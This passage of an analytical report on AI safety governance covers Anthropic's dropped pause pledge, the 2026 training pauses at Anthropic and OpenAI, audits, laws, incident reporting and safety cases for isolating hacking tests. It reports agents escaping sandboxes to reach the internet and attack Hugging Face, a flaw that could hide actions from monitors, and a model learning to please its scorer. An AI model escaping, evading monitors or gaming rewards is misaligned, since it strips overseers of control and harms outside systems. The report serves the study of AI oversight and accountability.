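Kroll and colleagues rely mostly on case studies, which can't show how many organisations had the same good habits and suffered accidents anyway. They also warn that managers can't simply install a culture. Their point about authority is easier to check at AI companies, because Anthropic once had a published rule for when it would stop, and both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work in 2026.

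### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance agreement.

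Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a published safety roadmap and on risk reports, and it provides for outside reviewers to examine them.

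*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum defending the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old text warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

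Both sides may be describing the document accurately. Its text allowed revision, but employees spoke of it as binding. A company that can release itself from a promise is most likely to do so when rivals are close, which is also when the promise matters most. Barkett and colleagues propose a test for telling learning from drift, and a policy that loosens because of competition counts as drift under that test. Anthropic could answer that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That is a serious argument for binding every developer at once, and a reason not to count on any one company's pledge.

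### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI paused parts of their work in 2026 anyway. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Developers set the tasks in training environments, each with a program that scores the result. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

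| What the company paused | What triggered the pause | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments, for about a month from April | Faulty environments were appearing faster than staff could fix them | Staff rebuilt the system and recertified the environments they had fixed |
| OpenAI: research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, from July | The attack on Hugging Face | Staff cleared each type of work separately |
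| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The attack, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | The intrusions it disclosed in July | A program that blocks escape attempts, and an agreed set of practices for outside testers |
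| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | The same intrusions | A similar program, though some environments were still paused at the end of August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days from 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Repairs, after AI agents had tested the defences |

In every case the company itself decided to stop and judged when it was safe to restart. Neither company's account names the person who gave the order. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more formal process. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

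OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had acted more in line with the high-reliability pattern. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to please whoever scored it, threw away three days of training, and changed the environments. During the April freeze, they flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job.

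Even so, Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. It suspects that the remaining faults contributed to its summer incidents.

OpenAI's new alert rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue an activity after an alarm. When a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In early July, by contrast, staff restarted the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing.

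Stopping a model has become easier as well. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Deciding to give the order takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, so with the 30-minute review an agent could keep working for about an hour, compared with days in July. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, or $2 million for every $10 million, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

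A pause gives a company time to find faults, but the company may still miss important ones. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had strengthened its research systems, and about a month later a model reached the internet through a configuration error. During the second pause, OpenAI's test agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through other flaws, which OpenAI says it then repaired. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't mean that no route exists.

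Outsiders had little part in deciding whether the repairs were good enough. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected safeguards in use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

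OpenAI complained that its pause had hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

### Employees who raise concerns

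In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on suspicion of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside safety researcher. The three had been warning colleagues about new designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

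The published facts don't establish who is right. Punishing people for talking to outsiders can discourage warnings even when a company has a legitimate secret to protect. Kroll and colleagues consider protected channels for warnings essential for this reason. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with power to act, but it doesn't protect them for telling an independent researcher.

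### The surgical safety checklist

Surgery provides a warning about precautions that are quick, effective in a trial and required everywhere. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist takes a few minutes and has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room.

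Alex Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009. They compared adult patients treated before each hospital introduced the checklist with a different group treated afterwards. Complications fell by about a third and deaths by almost half.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues compared surgical results at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each one adopted a checklist. Their 2014 study found no statistically significant improvement.

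| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape argued in an editorial that the Ontario checklist had probably failed because teams weren't really using it. Hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but teams can easily tick a box without having the conversation it records. If proper use prevents 47% of deaths, as the 2009 figures imply, but only a fifth of teams use the checklist properly, deaths would fall by about 9%. The estimate for Ontario was a 9% fall in the odds of death, with a plausible range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

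The 2009 study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements made during the same months could have contributed to the result, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. In the four richer locations, whose patients resembled Ontario's more closely, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

A trial in two Norwegian hospitals, published by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, had a stronger design because it introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order. This let the researchers separate the checklist's effect from general improvement. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. The checklist therefore seems to reduce complications when a hospital introduces it with training and attention. Ontario's results suggest that when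 hospitals are required to report use, they can report near-perfect compliance even if teams change little about how they work.

An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake. If it counts the companies that say they check isolation before each test, it will learn very little about how many test machines can reach the internet.

### Binding duties

A legal duty changes behaviour by adding a penalty for skipping a precaution. A careful company also knows that its rivals face the same requirement. The table covers the main rules for developers of the most capable models as of December 2026, with the White House accord for comparison.

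| Instrument | Who is covered | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of these models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | Documentation from all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the riskiest models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
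| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow, and incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Published safety plans and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
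| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None | Signed September 2026 |

The European rules give the regulator the most direct power. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

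California mostly lets each company write its own safety rules and then requires it to follow them. A large developer can be fined for breaking its published framework. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore still withdraw a pledge to pause, but it has to do so openly rather than quietly ignore the pledge.

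The size of the penalty matters. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $2 million monitoring system because it would save only $0.5 million on average. A guaranteed fine of $1 million for skipping it would raise the saving to $1.5 million, which is still too little. If the company had a turnover of $5 billion, however, a fine of 3% would be $150 million, and a chance of just over 1% of being fined would be enough to make the system worth buying. The Commission won't always impose the maximum, and bad publicity may hurt a company more than a small fine. But a large developer that looked only at the penalty could treat California's as a minor expense.

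### Audits

Auditors change behaviour by making it harder for a company to claim a precaution it doesn't take. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

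The terms limit what these auditors can say. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused and how redactions affect its conclusions.

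thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", although employees aren't supposed to share information about the design of its models.

These auditors work at the invitation of the companies they examine, so a company could decline to invite a harsh auditor back. The Commission can evaluate a model without an invitation. But even an independent finding prevents an accident only if someone has to act on it. Kroll and colleagues ask what use an outside test is if managers routinely release products that fail it.

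### Incident reporting

When a company reports an accident or near miss, others can look for the same fault, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a deadline of five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

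These deadlines run from the time a company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up detection. Anthropic, for example, didn't discover a January intrusion until August. Unless the law also requires monitoring, a company can have nothing to report because it doesn't look for incidents.

Legal definitions can also exclude useful warnings. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it isn't clear that the law would have required a report, although a high-reliability organisation would regard the attack as one of the most valuable warnings it could get.

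Kroll and colleagues point to schemes in aviation and medicine that protect people who report hazards. In American aviation, pilots send reports to NASA instead of the regulator, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI would have to deny this protection to companies that knowingly skip a precaution, or they could escape penalties by reporting themselves.

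### Liability and insurance

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". In terms of the adoption rule, he wants OpenAI to bear a larger share of the harm.

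CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

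Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. This may matter more than compensation, because the attack did limited damage and paying for it would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. Taking away profits removes part of the reward for moving fast, but it is hard to calculate how much a company earned by skipping one safeguard.

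Liability also works slowly. Bonta filed his case four months after the attack, and in that time OpenAI changed its monitoring, paused training twice and resumed it. The threat of a suit can influence a company before an accident, but only if its managers expect a court to find out what they did. This makes records and incident reports useful to courts as well as engineers.

Insurers could reward careful developers, but none of the three laws above requires developers to carry insurance, and some of the insurance industry is moving away from covering AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect a customer's precautions against it.

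### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so it relies on reputation and the government's goodwill. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord may have had some effect. Seven weeks later, OpenAI said its agreements with the four assessors supported its commitments under the accord. But Altman had promised outside evaluators before the accord existed, and California was about to sue, so the accord's separate influence is hard to measure.

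Kroll and colleagues describe an old dispute about whether dangerous industries can regulate themselves. Supporters think such an industry has reason to do so because it needs public trust and wants to stay independent of regulators. Critics think that, without enforcement, companies will appear to adopt safety measures but carry on as before. Anthropic's dropped pledge supports the critics, because the company said it dropped the pledge under pressures that an enforceable rule for everyone would relieve. A voluntary accord can still be useful as a draft if legislators later make the parts that work compulsory.

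### Objections to binding rules

Rules can keep a practice in place after it has become outdated. The American seat-belt interlock remained compulsory until Congress ended the requirement, and AI changes much faster than cars did. Measures of AI can also become outdated quickly. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed setting capability limits based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories.

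Legislators can respond by specifying the required result and letting engineers choose the method. For example, a law might require that no test agent can reach an outside system without permission. California goes further and lets each company's framework set most of the requirements, which also makes it easier for a company to set itself a low standard. A law that sets a minimum and gives a regulator the power to raise it would avoid the worst of both problems, provided the regulator has enough expert staff.

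A second complaint is that rules reward paperwork. Kroll and colleagues share this worry. They quote a description of some risk documents as "expensive but meaningless rituals", and add that having many irrelevant documents can be worse than having none, because they hide the decisions that matter. Ontario's reports of near-perfect compliance could be an example.

Detailed records help investigators work out how an accident happened. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this reason, and without detailed records nobody could have reconstructed the last six seconds before the self-driving car crash in Tempe. A document is useful when somebody has to make a decision with it or can check it against events. OpenAI has said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. This requirement will be more than paperwork if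 a reviewer can stop the run because of what the documentation contains.

Finally, compliance costs may favour large firms. A cost of $2 million a year is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 20% for one that earns $10 million. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out. OpenAI argues that common standards would protect more careful developers from a competitive disadvantage. This is a good reason to have such standards, but it is also an argument that suits a market leader.

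California's $500 million revenue threshold spares small firms most of the cost of compliance. The EU bases its strictest duties on a model's capability and training, so they don't apply to an ordinary start-up that builds an app on someone else's model. But a revenue threshold leaves out small organisations that can do serious harm. Irregular, the testing company whose configuration mistake exposed outsiders to several developers' models, wouldn't be covered as a developer under California's law. A better exemption would depend on how dangerous the work is, so that a small company testing a powerful model without its usual safeguards would have to isolate it as securely as a large company does.

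## Assigning each precaution and checking that it is in place

A rule that test machines must be isolated does little good if nobody is assigned to isolate them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on accidents in software-run systems, treats safety as a problem of control. Somebody has to keep the system out of dangerous states, and that person needs the power to act and enough information to know when to act. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to AI.

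### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's analysis begins with hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions around it are bad enough. An open internet connection on a machine used for hacking tests is a hazard even while the agent on it does nothing wrong. The people who run the test can control the connection but not how well strangers protect their servers, so they turn the hazard into a constraint, such as "no test machine may have a route to the internet".

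Enforcing a constraint usually takes several levels of people and machines, which Leveson calls the safety control structure. Legislators set constraints on companies, managers set them on engineers, and engineers build them into software. Each level also needs feedback from the one below. If a manager orders the machines to be isolated but never hears whether they are, the manager can't ensure that the order is followed.

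According to Dobbe, any controller, whether a person or a program, needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and an accurate model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match the system. The Chernobyl operators could move the control rods, but they received the figure they needed many minutes late and didn't know what the rods would do.

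Making each part more reliable won't fix this kind of problem. Leveson found that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The program did what its programmers intended, but nobody had worked out what it should do or must never do. Dobbe adds that outsourcing makes such flaws more likely because it puts extra steps between the people who understand how a system will be used and the people who program it.

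One of Dobbe's examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that if the designers had included the effect of a false accusation in their model of the system, they would have seen the need for constraints such as a proper way to contest a decision.

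### Six jobs in isolating a test environment

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to find out whether a new model can break into computer systems. The model runs on the developer's servers and sends commands to test machines that the contractor owns. Isolating those machines involves at least six jobs, and the table gives one reasonable way to divide them.

| Job | Who does it | What they should be able to produce afterwards |
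|---|---|---|
| Specify the isolation | Developer's security team | A written list of everything the test machines may connect to |
| Build it | Contractor's network engineers | A design in which machines stay offline until someone connects them |
| Configure it for this test | Contractor's test staff | The settings, and the name of whoever entered them |
| Verify it before the run | A contractor employee who did not configure it | Results of attempts to reach the internet from every machine |
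| Stop the run | Staff on duty at either company | The times of the alert and the shutdown |
| Report a failure | Developer's incident team | Notices to the victims and to anyone else who may have the same fault |

The specification has to be more precise than "no internet access". Test machines often fetch software from an internal server that keeps copies of files from the internet. An agent that can take over that server may be able to reach the internet through it, so the specification should state whether test machines may use the server.

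Verification should include testing the machines as well as reading the paperwork, because a machine may not do what its settings file was meant to make it do. The contractor can test this by trying to open a connection, and has to repeat the test after each change to the network because the earlier result is then out of date.

The people on duty need permission to stop a run without asking first. They should also have more than one way to stop one, which is one of Leveson's design principles. Here the developer can make its servers stop answering, and the contractor can switch off the test machines.

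Reporting may reach outside both companies. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's view that the law should require prompt written notice to organisations whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing. The duty would apply only if the model got past security controls and materially accessed, altered or destroyed something. Nobody would have to report an unsuccessful attack, even though it might expose the same fault in the isolation.

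### When each party relies on the other

Suppose 2% of test set-ups have an open connection by mistake, and a check finds 95% of these mistakes. If one named person has the job of checking and does it 98% of the time, about one set-up in 700 will still have an open connection.

Suppose both companies are expected to check, but neither has final responsibility. Each believes the other is careful, so each checks only 30% of the time. An open connection will then survive in about one set-up in 100, roughly seven times worse. A second checker is still useful if both do the job. If each company checked 98% of the time, independently of the other, an open connection would survive in only about one set-up in 10,000.

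An open connection can go unnoticed for months because it doesn't interfere with the test. The machines behave normally until an agent looks for a way out, so a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular can persist without either company getting feedback that would correct it.

The developer can solve much of this problem by programming its servers to start a run only after receiving a recent, successful check from every test machine. If both companies forget the check, the run doesn't start. But the check must be quick and rarely fail by mistake, or busy staff will look for a way round it, as drivers did with the seat-belt interlock.

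### Two rules for dividing responsibility

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. In the example, the contractor owns the machines and might verify their isolation in ten minutes. The developer would need accounts on those machines and a map of the network, which might take a day to arrange. Under Calabresi's rule, the check therefore falls to the contractor.

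The developer can prevent other failures more easily. It knows, perhaps weeks before the contractor could find out, that the new model is much better at hacking than the last one. It can warn the contractor, and it can avoid telling the model that everything it encounters is simulated.

Another rule is to give responsibility to whoever has the power to stop the activity. The developer can halt its model whatever is happening on the contractor's machines, so it should receive the alerts and have someone ready to act on them. The developer also has power over the timetable, because a contractor that gets most of its income from one developer may hesitate to postpone a test that the developer wants by Friday. If the developer sets the deadline, it should be responsible for leaving enough time to check.

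The two rules can select different parties, and this is most awkward when the contractor is small. Suppose a year of careful checks costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. The checks are worth $1 million to society. But a contractor with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, so under strict liability the checks save it no more than $50,000, and it has little financial reason to pay for them.

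The contractor can still do the work, as long as the developer is also liable if it isn't done. That liability gives the developer a reason to pay for the checks and ask for the results. This arrangement uses Calabresi's rule to assign the task and the power rule to assign responsibility for making sure it is done.

### Blame and accountability

Leveson warns that "blame is the enemy of safety". A technician who expects to be fired for leaving a connection open is safest closing it and telling nobody. Other teams with the same fault then learn nothing. Blame can also end an investigation too soon, because once investigators have a culprit they may not ask why one person's slip was enough to cause an accident.

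Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, believes he lost his job because of how he communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports his claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account.

People harmed by an accident still deserve an answer, and a company that never faces consequences has less reason to take precautions. Dobbe rejects the idea that Leveson's approach lets people escape responsibility, and he recommends what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a just culture. An organisation with a just culture decides in advance how it will judge mistakes, keeps that process separate from performance reviews, and allows appeals. It includes people who understand the work in the process, and it doesn't leave the choice of judges entirely to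 senior managers.

Much of the conflict disappears if the organisation is held responsible for the system and its staff can report honest mistakes without being punished. A technician who reports an open connection should keep their job. If the company never assigned anyone to check the connection, it should pay for the damage. A technician who skips the check and makes up the result shouldn't have the same protection, because other people will rely on it.

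### What outsiders need in order to check

An inspector can see whether a saw has a guard, but many requirements on AI have no comparable test. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) found this in *Position* when they compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical tools available at the time.

The EU's strictest duties depend partly on how much computing a developer uses to train a model. Reuel and colleagues found no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model. One proposal is to build chips that limit or record the number of calculations they perform. An inspector could compare that record with the developer's declaration.

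The EU also requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. In 2024 many kinds of risk had no evaluations, and researchers were often unsure whether the existing ones measured what they were supposed to. Developers and governments have built many more tests since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how models behave in real use.

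Reuel and colleagues warn that a poorly designed requirement can burden researchers without making anything safer. They want more research on the missing tools, and more technical experts in government to decide which risks matter, write precise requirements and check compliance. They don't expect tools to settle questions of value, such as what counts as fair treatment.

Network isolation is easier to check than most properties of an AI system. A small program on each test machine can try to contact an outside server, and a single success shows that the isolation has failed. If every attempt fails, the inspector learns only that the routes the program tried are closed. OpenAI therefore uses its strongest models to look for less obvious routes. In November OpenAI said that teams of these models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries, and contact agents they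 are supposed to be separated from.

Evaluators also need records that nobody can secretly change. OpenAI has recommended keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An outsider would still have to trust the company to set up the storage properly.

A chain of digital fingerprints would require less trust because it makes the record tamper-evident. A program calculates each fingerprint, a short code, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an evaluator each day, the evaluator can detect any later change to the earlier entries.

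Neither method prevents false entries like those METR found after the attack on Hugging Face. The most useful record for checking isolation is therefore one the agent can't write to, such as a log of connections kept by separate network equipment.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A safety case explains why a developer thinks a system is safe enough, which records and test results don't do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Because the developer has to write down each step of its reasoning, an outsider can dispute a particular one instead of arguing about whether the company is generally careful.

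Safety cases usually concern systems about to go into use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would apply the idea earlier. It sets out what companies should document before they continue a major reinforcement learning run. Starting earlier makes sense because a model never meant for release did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

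OpenAI would like the documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complicated ways.

The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes the review that would follow. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

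Letting any one reviewer veto a dangerous run is more likely to stop it than requiring a majority to object. Suppose three reviewers would each object to a dangerous run half the time, and they decide independently. At least one would object 87.5% of the time, but a majority would object only 50% of the time. The advantage would be smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company.

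Training would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, and the company would have a plan to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermined the safety case. Auditors would get enough access to check the safety case.

The proposal would make senior leaders in charge of a training run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. That would give them a reason to care about safety, but also a reason to hope that nobody reports an incident, which could undermine the rest of the proposal. Dekker recommends keeping performance reviews separate from incident response for much the same reason. OpenAI could reduce the problem by rewarding leaders for finding and reporting faults early, instead of for having few incidents on record.

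The guidelines don't cover how employees or customers use a finished model, and OpenAI was still implementing them in September. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases, but outsiders can't judge their quality without reading one.

### A short safety case

A safety case for the contractor's hacking test might claim that the agent can't harm any computer outside the test network. Whoever writes it must first decide which parts of the world belong to the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that a boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks the designers are responsible for, while one that is too wide makes them answer for things they can't control. Here the boundary should include the internal server that supplies software, because the agent can reach it.

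The overall claim depends on three smaller ones, with invented evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines have no route to the internet | Attempts to connect from every machine failed an hour before the run | The attempts covered every route, and nobody has changed the network since |
| The agent can't break through the isolation | An earlier model failed to escape in 500 attempts | The new model is no better at escaping |
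| Staff will stop an escaped agent before it does harm | The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes | Real escapes look like staged ones |

The weakest assumption is the one about how good the new model is at hacking, because the developer is running the test to find that out.

Even without that problem, 500 failed attempts would be limited evidence. At the 95% confidence level, they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.6% per attempt. With 1,200 agents, as in OpenAI's July tests, that could mean seven escapes. If the agents share what they learn, their chances may be much higher than separate attempts suggest.

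The developer could begin with a few agents on machines that hold nothing valuable and have no physical connection to other networks. It could also let an early version of the new model try to break the isolation before the main test. OpenAI's guidelines recommend such an attack, provided it has its own safety analysis, because it is itself a dangerous test.

A safety case remains useful after the test starts. UK AISI suggests that when someone finds a new way round a model's safeguards, the team responding could consult the safety case to decide whether the existing protection is still sufficient. In this example, if someone discovers an unlisted connection, the claim about routes is false and the run should stop.

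Long doubts that established safety engineering can handle highly capable AI. Safety engineers usually consider harm from a system's intended use under stated conditions, rather than harm from an attacker. That distinction is hard to maintain when an agent tries to escape, because the system under test has become the attacker. UK AISI didn't expect its early safety case sketches in 2024 to give high confidence, and thought most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments. It is still worth writing a safety case before the run, because doing so can reveal that the whole safety argument depends on one doubtful assumption.

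### Checkers that need checking

Evaluators who test dangerous abilities have to run dangerous systems. Irregular was supposed to help developers find risks, but its misconfigured tests exposed outsiders to them. AISI created a similar danger by giving agents open internet access. Evaluators therefore need to assign the same six jobs as anyone else running such tests, and someone outside the evaluator's organization should see the results of the isolation check.

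Evaluators who work inside a company create other risks, because they may see secrets useful to rivals or criminals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on secure workspaces, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the company also decides much of what its critics can see.

### The embedded evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and verify that companies follow their safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

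Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, so Accenture is an odd first choice.

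METR is a better fit. It began receiving employee-like access to Anthropic in October. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, except for user data, legal material and information about model design. Anthropic can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but it can't forbid publication.

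OpenAI announced its arrangements two months after Altman's promise, and they are narrower.

| Company | Evaluator | Scope | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
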